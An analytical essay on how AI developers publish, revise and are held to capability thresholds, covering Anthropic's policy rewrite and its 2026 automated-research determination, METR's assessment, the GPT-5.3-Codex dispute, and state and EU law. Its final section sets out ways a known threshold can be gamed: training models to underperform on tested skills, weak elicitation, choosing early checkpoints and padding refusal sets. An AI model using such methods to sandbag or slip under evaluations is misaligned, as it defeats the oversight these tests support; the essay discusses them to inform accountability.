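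Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If it had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk, it would wait until its own precautions were at least as good.

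Outsiders would find either promise hard to enforce because they would have to know what Anthropic believed about other companies' secret projects. Anthropic itself warned that it would often lack information about those projects. Irving (2026) argued in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that promising any conditional pause means promising to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which companies tend not to do. So p in the condition is low even though the text is public.

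Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem, where each company would behave more safely only if the others did. If one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had expected governments to step in by the time models became this capable, but they had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had concluded that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

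These reasons partly fit the condition. Competition had made C very large, and no plausible loss of reputation would outweigh it. But Anthropic was also claiming that pausing alone would be bad for everyone, which is a different objection. Schelling's victim wants to keep the promise believable because the kidnapper will respond by letting him go. A promise to pause is much less useful if competitors won't respond to it. People disagree about whether they would. GovAI thought that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act, while Karnofsky expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and to encourage its rivals.

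### Revisable plans or broken promises

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and he defended it with reasons that would apply even without competition. He argued that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules for models that don't exist. He said a rule that turns out to be wrong makes it harder to do the right thing later, and staff who find it unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He also thought the old policy had put pressure on the company's risk assessments.

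Karnofsky thought a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner will finish faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record. The classifiers had been an achievable goal. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the security they required ready without stopping development, possibly for years. Under the Roadmap, missing a goal would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders, which he thought would be enough incentive.

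This is a good argument for people who already trust the company. Someone who suspects it will act badly under pressure wants a promise so that they don't have to rely on its judgement. Karnofsky acknowledged this worry but didn't think any policy text could make a company behave well if nobody there cared about safety. He also doubted that any leading developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy, whatever it had promised.

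GovAI first reacted negatively to the change but viewed it more favourably after closer study. It considered three possibilities. Anthropic could keep its promise to pause, and fall behind as a result. It could keep the promise but use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. GovAI preferred the last, though it thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It was less troubled than some critics because it had already doubted that the company would pause. In return, it wanted firmer commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals or board approval before releasing highly capable models.

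Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the promise, but he still held that it had broken its word. People had relied on the old policy when deciding whether to work for the company or support it, and Anthropic had benefited. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear. Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

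Thomas thought critics were reading too much into that exchange. But he conceded that the first policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they were, and that this reflected poor judgement, including his own. Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable and should have never been published" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable anyway.

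Karnofsky wanted people to judge revisions on their merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. Mowshowitz replied that the promise had been worth something only because "if you break the commitments, people will get mad at you". That anger is part of L. If everyone forgave each sensible revision, companies could revise more freely, but readers would have less reason to rely on the next promise. Karnofsky and Mowshowitz largely agree about this trade-off but disagree about which side matters more.

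Nobody has measured how much the rewrite hurt Anthropic. The company still completed the largest initial public offering on record in November, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before Nolan (2026) published *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But Nolan connects the conflict mainly with fears that the company is speeding up the use of AI to build better AI, so it should not be attributed entirely to the rewrite.

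### Publication without a binding promise

In the rewrite, Anthropic withdrew its promised response but went on publishing its thresholds. If the promise had been in a confidential memo, competition would have made a pause just as expensive, and the security would have been just as hard to build. The board could also have deleted the promise without anyone outside knowing. The rewrite is therefore weak evidence against publishing thresholds. It is much stronger evidence that a company's reputation isn't enough to make it keep a promise whose cost has no obvious limit.

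Publicity let people object to the change and probably slowed it, since Karnofsky thought the revision was urgent but needed a year to get it through. If he was right about the old policy, that delay was a real drawback. But a public promise would be worth little if a company could easily abandon it, so some difficulty in revising it is unavoidable.

A public promise helps a company immediately by attracting recruits and reassuring critics, but the company may not have to act on it until years later, if ever. A company can therefore benefit from a promise it is unlikely to keep, even without intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by stating its exceptions as prominently as the promise. The promise might then have impressed fewer people, but those who relied on it would have known about the exceptions.

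In April 2026 Anthropic added that its new policy did not rule out other pauses. The added sentence, which appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its formal commitments don't cover. The company did something similar in November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He cited no incident or capability threshold. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't suggest that investors considered a short delay expensive.

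A company may slow down without having promised to. Mowshowitz had pledged in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the six-week delay qualifies. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Without a published trigger, though, outsiders could not have predicted the delay, and they can't tell what would justify ending it. Anthropic may extend it if, in its own judgment, it hasn't made enough progress by January. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that reproduces the announcement, asked whether the company might have just finished one stage of training and moved its computers to the next. Another replied that an insider would expose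 such a deception. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Amodei now wants the law to block companies from training or releasing models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. A company could then no longer remove this restriction by rewriting its own policy, and its competitors would face the same delay.

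## How outsiders use a published threshold to hold a company to account

To hold a company to a capability threshold, outsiders need the threshold's wording, evidence about the company's models, someone competent to compare the two, and a consequence the company would rather avoid.

The wording, the evidence, the comparison or the consequence can be missing. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether a test score crosses the threshold. Without evidence, they have only the company's verdict. A breach can also sit in public documents for months because nobody with the right knowledge has compared them. And if a breach has no consequence, the company can admit it and carry on. In the condition from the previous section, wording, evidence and comparison determine p, the chance that someone can prove a breach, and the consequence determines L, the company's loss.

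Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a good test case because it contains a number, which is rare, and because an outside evaluator saw much of the private evidence in 2026. Anthropic worries that automating AI research could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner.

### How Anthropic defined the threshold

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and later split it into two levels. By 10 February 2026 it was having trouble applying the lower level, full automation of entry-level research work. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

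Two weeks later, Anthropic published the rewrite, RSP 3.0, which tested whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April the company chose the first reading. It said this did not significantly change the policy, but conceded in the changelog that the revision involved "some substantive changes".

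In July Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its usual pace, even if progress would have slowed to a third of that pace without them. AI would then be tripling the speed of research, but Anthropic reasoned that this trend might continue, with the slowdown from other causes cancelling the help from AI. The company wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI at an ever faster rate.

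Under the current wording, Anthropic can reach the threshold by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It can also reach it through "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
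- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

The policy's example starts with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. A company progressing twice as fast would make that 81-fold gain in one year.

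Doubling researchers' productivity is a much lower bar. For an 81-fold total gain in a year when computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. If labour merely doubled, algorithms would improve at about 1.4 times the normal pace, and the year's total gain would be about 14-fold. Cotra estimated the labour needed at four to nine times the normal amount, and perhaps ten times by now, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

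If Anthropic had kept the productivity reading, an outsider could have argued from public figures that the company had crossed its threshold by the summer. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, started from Anthropic's published statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was of similar quality, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagreed.

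Anthropic's reasons for both revisions make sense for a threshold about runaway progress. Still, each time it resolved an ambiguity, it chose the reading that is harder to meet. Anyone can see this because the company publishes the old versions and marks the changes.

The number is also less exact than it looks, because Anthropic does not name an index for "AI capabilities overall", and the same year can fall above or below two depending on how they are measured.

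### The evidence available before November

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, gave the public little support for its conclusion on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and judged the support inadequate. It thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

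Much of the other evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked the reviewers to comment on any particular redaction. The company had relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring and the survey, and had only summarised the survey's results. Anthropic now discloses every redaction in its public reports, but those disclosures do not cover evidence that was never included in the reports.

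The August Risk Report shows more clearly how a true sentence can mislead readers. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR had disclosed about the private version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

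In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its published threshold of two by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", matched the central estimate. But the more important information was that the company could not tell which side of the threshold it was on, and Anthropic included that only in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

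### November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to give investors a prospectus describing its risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the original filing with its two amendments.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic or METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
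| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold |

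In the last amendment, Anthropic based its determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It also removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The system card and the determination can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The card assessed one model, which did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, while the determination concerned the pace of progress across models. The policy also lets the company act on a doubling that it only expects. Anthropic needs that option because, as it told investors, much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have built the models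 that produced it.

METR's assessment was the best outside evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

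One piece of evidence that METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores rose at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have exaggerated the later rise.

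METR had to rely more on judgement to explain what caused the increase. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. In informal polls, they put their personal speedup from the best internal model at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

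Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its findings, but not what the redacted evidence was.

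### An outsider makes the comparison

On 6 November Cotra compared METR's public findings with the wording of the threshold and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anyone else with the two documents could have done the same, which is a strong argument for publishing the wording.

Outsiders had some evidence on each condition in Anthropic's threshold, but could not settle whether all of them were met. The policy requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained over an extended period without significant help from AI. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, so a doubling from that rate would not have been enough if an earlier period had been faster. The policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards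 Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis.

Anthropic's announcement four days later doesn't show that Cotra or METR changed the company's mind. Anthropic had warned investors on 2 November, before either of them published, and it cited expectations, whereas METR and Cotra had written about acceleration that had already happened.

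Without METR, outsiders would have had much less to compare. The scores of unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In Mowshowitz's view, they also made it untenable to argue that Mythos had been a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed, as someone looking only at released models could.

### What the determination required

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Under RSP 3.4 the company plans a set of measures:

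- It will pursue ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It had already launched these in April.
- It will log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.
- It will assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and test whether its own auditing methods can catch problems.
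- Its internal testers will become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined.
- It will publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one expert outside party.

Outsiders can see whether a reviewed report appears, but not whether the logs are complete. Anthropic also set no deadline in this part of the policy, so a critic would struggle to show that the company was late.

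The industry-wide recommendations for the same threshold are far more demanding, and Anthropic has not promised to meet them unilaterally. They include security against attackers backed by top-tier states and controls that would stop even the company's chief executive from misusing its models.

The determination also exposed a gap in the published text. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and is significantly redacted. It defines these as models that it concludes have crossed the automated-research threshold. But in November it decided that the company's rate of progress had met the threshold, without naming a model. Read strictly, the text might not require a full review until Anthropic designates one. A looser reading would apply the duty to the next report, and the separate plan for reviewed reports supports that reading. Anthropic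 told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

Anthropic's promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead of competitors is easier to apply. The promise covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop", so it could take effect before the model exists. The public still does not know whether Anthropic believes it is ahead.

### What people had to take on trust

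Critics disagreed more about the missing evidence than about the verdict. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR did not endorse this argument, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

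Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them to get the assessment at all. He also supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Brinsa objected that even an accurate disclosure may come too late for anyone to act on it, because a model can help build its successor while the public still knows only about the previous generation.

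McCandlish's argument is stronger here than it would be for a weapons test, because evidence about what speeds up AI research is useful to anyone trying to speed it up, including companies with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic could have told the public in August that its estimate was close to two and might exceed two, without revealing any methods. It could also give a rough range for the acceleration it now expects and a date by which it expects to reach it. The filing contains neither the range nor the date, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the evidence it kept METR from sharing.

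Because Anthropic had published the wording of its threshold, outsiders could establish that the company was near it, notice when its language to investors changed, and list the measures it is now obliged to take. They had to trust Anthropic and METR about why progress had accelerated, and they had only Anthropic's word for the forecast that decided the matter. If the threshold had been secret, they would have had METR's finding that progress had doubled, but would not have known that Anthropic had once said it would act at that point.

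### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune reported the allegation and OpenAI's response.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring, at that level, safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only when a model had High cyber capability and could also act autonomously over long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, and it was confident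 that it had complied with the law.

The two sides agreed on the level the model had reached and the safeguards OpenAI had used, but disagreed about what the framework required at that level. Publication let an outsider find the problem within days, but the framework's unclear wording on the required response gave the company a defence. OpenAI's intended rule may well have been sensible, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do harm unsupervised. If so, the company could have corrected the text before the release.

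Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, and the office would not say whether it was investigating. OpenAI still had not replaced the disputed text by September.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and to release a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

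A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Keeping the text makes later investigation possible, and a retained document is much better evidence of a secret threshold than an employee's memory.

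The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that raised $81 billion in its share offering, the fine matters less than a public finding that it had misled people.

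New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents to a new state office. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI disclose more to officials than to the public. They send the European Union's AI Office their framework and, before release, a detailed report on each model that could pose systemic risks. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies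 up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information.

SB 53 and similar laws don't necessarily cover the thresholds that outsiders argue about. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its RSP that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and complies with these laws through separate documents. California can punish a misleading public statement about the automated-research threshold if the statement concerns catastrophic risk. But Anthropic could fail to follow its RSP without violating the framework that the law enforces.

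Securities law may have done as much as AI law to make the November determination public. An American company is liable to investors for materially false or misleading statements in the documents it files to sell shares, even if it made them by mistake. Anthropic had to keep those documents accurate while its assessment was changing, and it amended the paragraph twice in 15 days. A company that never sells shares to the public would not have this reason to disclose.

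### Whether liability encourages vague wording

A developer that can be punished for breaking its framework has a reason to write one that is hard to break. If it promises to act when a model scores 70 percent on a named test, a prosecutor needs only the score to prove that the model crossed the threshold. Proving that a model gave "meaningful" assistance requires expert witnesses, and the company can call its own. The good-faith defence makes enforcement harder still, because a vague sentence has many reasonable readings.

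The August Risk Report shows how hard such a case could be to prove. A critic could call "not yet by a factor of 2" misleading, since Anthropic privately thought it might have exceeded that factor. Anthropic could answer that its central estimate was below 2. To prove the case, the critic would need the private version, which Anthropic had shown to METR and shares with its own staff but has not published.

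There is little evidence that liability has made companies' thresholds vaguer. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests in October 2024, before SB 53 existed, and OpenAI's disputed framework also predates the law. Companies have plenty of other reasons to be vague, and fines of $1 million are too small to add much incentive.

An exact threshold also helps the company legally, because it lets the company prove that it complied instead of hoping that the attorney general reads a vague threshold the same way it does. OpenAI would have been better off in February with a clause that specified when the extra safeguards applied. Cautious lawyers might therefore prefer exact wording for commitments that are easy to keep and vague wording for those that could stop a release, even though outsiders most need clarity about the latter.

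Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring precision, as the European code does by requiring measurable risk tiers. They could also protect companies that promptly report their own breaches. Larger fines alone would give companies more reason to use vague wording.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

Outsiders can also judge a framework before any model reaches its thresholds. In 2025 SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria based on risk management principles from industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and measures risks, what it does about them, and who inside the company is responsible.

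SaferAI gave the twelve companies scores of 8 to 35 percent. It calculated that a company would score 52 percent if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve already followed. So companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, but would still fall well short of the standard. Almost none had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development, and few looked systematically for previously unidentified risks.

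Such scores let investors, journalists and potential recruits compare twelve long documents without reading them all. Scorers need only the published text, so they can work without the company's cooperation. But a company with a good document may ignore it. A company could raise its score by promising to pause at a precise threshold, as Anthropic might have done with a sharper version of its 2023 policy, and lose the points only when it later withdrew the promise.

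A company's score also depends on the rater's criteria. SaferAI rewards quantitative limits because they work in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Someone who agrees with Anthropic that the science is too immature for fixed limits would give those criteria less weight and might rank the companies differently. Scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI's 2025 results describe Anthropic's policy before the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, so a reader who relied on them in late 2026 would be judging a promise Anthropic no longer makes.

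## How known thresholds are gamed and what secrecy can prevent

Outsiders checking whether a company has reached its threshold usually have to rely on the company's own measurements. A company that knows which result will oblige it to respond can change the measurement without reducing the danger. This gives companies an argument for secrecy, because nobody can aim for a result just below a threshold without knowing where the threshold is.

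In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them to steer the economy. Goodhart's law now refers to the general tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target.

### Honest drift and deliberate gaming

A measure can also lose its value without any cheating, as ExploitBench did once Astra scored 100 percent. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, lost its value more slowly. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating.

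Gaming, unlike drift, requires intent. Both can produce the same low score, so an outsider who sees only the score can't tell which has happened. A company can fix drift by building a newer test, but if it is gaming the old test, it will probably game the new one too.

Companies normally want high benchmark scores because they help sell models. A safety threshold gives them a reason to want low scores in a few narrow areas. The two aims are compatible, since a model can do very well at mathematics and programming while appearing to know little about viruses.

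### Five ways to avoid a trigger

The most direct way for a company to game a known threshold is to train its model to fail or refuse the kinds of questions it expects on the test, while leaving related abilities intact. Small tests with known contents are especially vulnerable. *How to game the METR plot* makes this point about METR's time-horizon measure, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. In 2025 the leading models were in the range of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks, all with public topics. A company could raise its score by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could lower its score by similar means.

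Testers can also get a low score by not trying very hard. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 20 percent of the time on a single attempt will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time. It is hard to prove that weak elicitation was deliberate, because the company may simply have run out of time before a release.

A company also chooses which version of a model to test. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside evaluators received "an early version of the checkpoint", meaning a saved copy of the model from before its release. Evaluators need time to do their work, and nothing suggests that xAI was trying to get a better result. But a company that wanted a better result could provide a copy saved before the last round of training improved the skill being tested.

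Staying just under a threshold is less clearly gaming. If the threshold is 50 and a company really does keep its model's capability at 49, it has done roughly what the threshold requires. It becomes gaming when the company adds the missing capability another way, for example by selling the model with software tools that the testers didn't use.

Finally, the company can reword the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), the full version of SaferAI's review, found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A public change log, like the one Anthropic keeps, makes such weakening easier to spot. The review also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors' models, which means the acceptable level of risk can rise for everyone even if no company changes its written commitments.

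A company with a vague threshold has little need for these methods, because it can decide that an alarming result isn't severe. Companies have the most reason to game numerical thresholds, but few have published any.

So far, nobody appears to have shown that an AI company deliberately lowered a model's score to keep it below a safety threshold. That is only mildly reassuring, because if a company did this successfully, the model would look safe.

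### A test that covers four skills out of ten

A company can bring its model below a threshold without making it much safer. Suppose the danger from a model depends equally on ten skills, each scored from 0 to 100. The test covers four of them, and the company has promised to add safeguards if their average reaches 50. At first the model scores 70 on all ten. The company then trains it to do worse on the four tested skills and leaves the other six alone.

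| | Four tested skills | Six untested skills | Test result | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| After | 45 | 70 | 45 | 60 |

The true average is (4 × 45 + 6 × 70) ÷ 10 = 60. The model is somewhat less dangerous than before but still well above the level at which the company promised to act, and the company no longer has to do anything.

Drift could produce the same test result without any dishonesty. If ordinary research raised the six untested skills to 85 while the four tested skills stayed at 45, the test score would again be 45, but the true average would be 69. That model would be more dangerous than the gamed one.

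If the company knows which four skills the test covers but not the cut-off, it might push those skills down to 30 to be safe. The test score would then be 30, while the true average would still be 54. Hiding the cut-off makes the company lower the tested skills a little further, but it doesn't make the test accurate.

Hiding the choice of skills works much better. Suppose an evaluator picks four of the ten at random after the company has finished training. If the company has lowered any four skills to 45, the test result falls below 50 only if the evaluator picks exactly those four. There are 210 ways to choose four skills from ten, so the trick has a 1 in 210 chance of working. To be sure of a low result, the company would have to lower every skill, which would actually make the model less dangerous.

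### The numbers that xAI and Magic published

xAI came closer than most developers to publishing exact cut-offs. Its *RMF Draft* (February 2025) contained a table of benchmarks with the numbers left open. For a test of practical virology, it gave the threshold as "X%", with 15 percent as an example, and noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent.

In August, xAI (2025) issued a finished framework with two numerical criteria for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

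Neither number limits a model's capabilities. The June 2026 version of xAI's later framework sorts worrying behaviour into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. The limit on restricted queries falls under abuse potential, and the limit on dishonesty falls under concerning propensities. A model could be extremely good at designing weapons and still pass both if it refused to help and didn't lie. That may be acceptable as long as the refusals hold, but someone who stole the model's weights could train the refusals away.

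Whether a model meets the limit on restricted queries also depends on the list of questions. Suppose a model answers 10 out of 100 harmful queries, which is twice the permitted rate. If the company adds 150 queries so obviously harmful that the model refuses them all, the rate falls to 10 in 250, or 4 percent, and the model passes. xAI tests refusals on its own dataset. There is no sign that it has padded the list, and in April 2026 it reported that Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. But because the cut-off was public and xAI controlled the questions, outsiders had little protection against gaming.

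The dishonesty limit has a different weakness. The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model could pass the test by being honest in ordinary conversations and still behave badly when given real power.

When xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 did poorly on MASK, the company said the result did not "pose serious concerns" because people would mostly use the model for programming. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the framework made no exception for programming models, and that xAI had not reported whether the model met the limit on restricted queries. The published threshold didn't bind xAI, so the company didn't need to game the test, but publishing it let a reader show that xAI had departed from its own rule.

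Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, tied its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy to a score on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems. If a model exceeded 50 percent accuracy, Magic had to add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities to the policy, along with planned safeguards, before developing the model much further or releasing it. The policy describes the dangers themselves in words. In the text that METR excerpted in December 2025, Magic calls these descriptions "high-level, illustrative capability levels". One describes a model that enables a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent.

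A trigger is harder to game when the company has its own reasons for wanting a high score. Magic's trigger is a programming score, and Magic sells programming ability, so making its model worse at programming would damage its product. A company would lose almost no customers by making its model worse at the virology questions in a weapons test. However, programming skill is a poor measure of biological danger, and a company could still test the model lazily or change the policy.

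### Computing power as a legal line

Some laws decide which models they cover by how much computation was used to train them. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk.

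Developers must know a legal threshold like this to obey it, and they can plan around it. A developer that intended to use 5 percent more than 10^26 operations could shorten the training run to stay within the limit. If progress follows Anthropic's example of a ninefold gain in a normal year, the cut would set the model back by only about eight days. The European law leaves less room for this, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

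In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates had been much higher. Under the wording of SB 53, most of these models would not count as frontier models, so the law would not require a report on each of them. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another developer might not.

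The disclosure doesn't settle how many of the most capable models are below the line. One reader commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more. The post says the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also raises the concern that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous models trained on smaller clusters.

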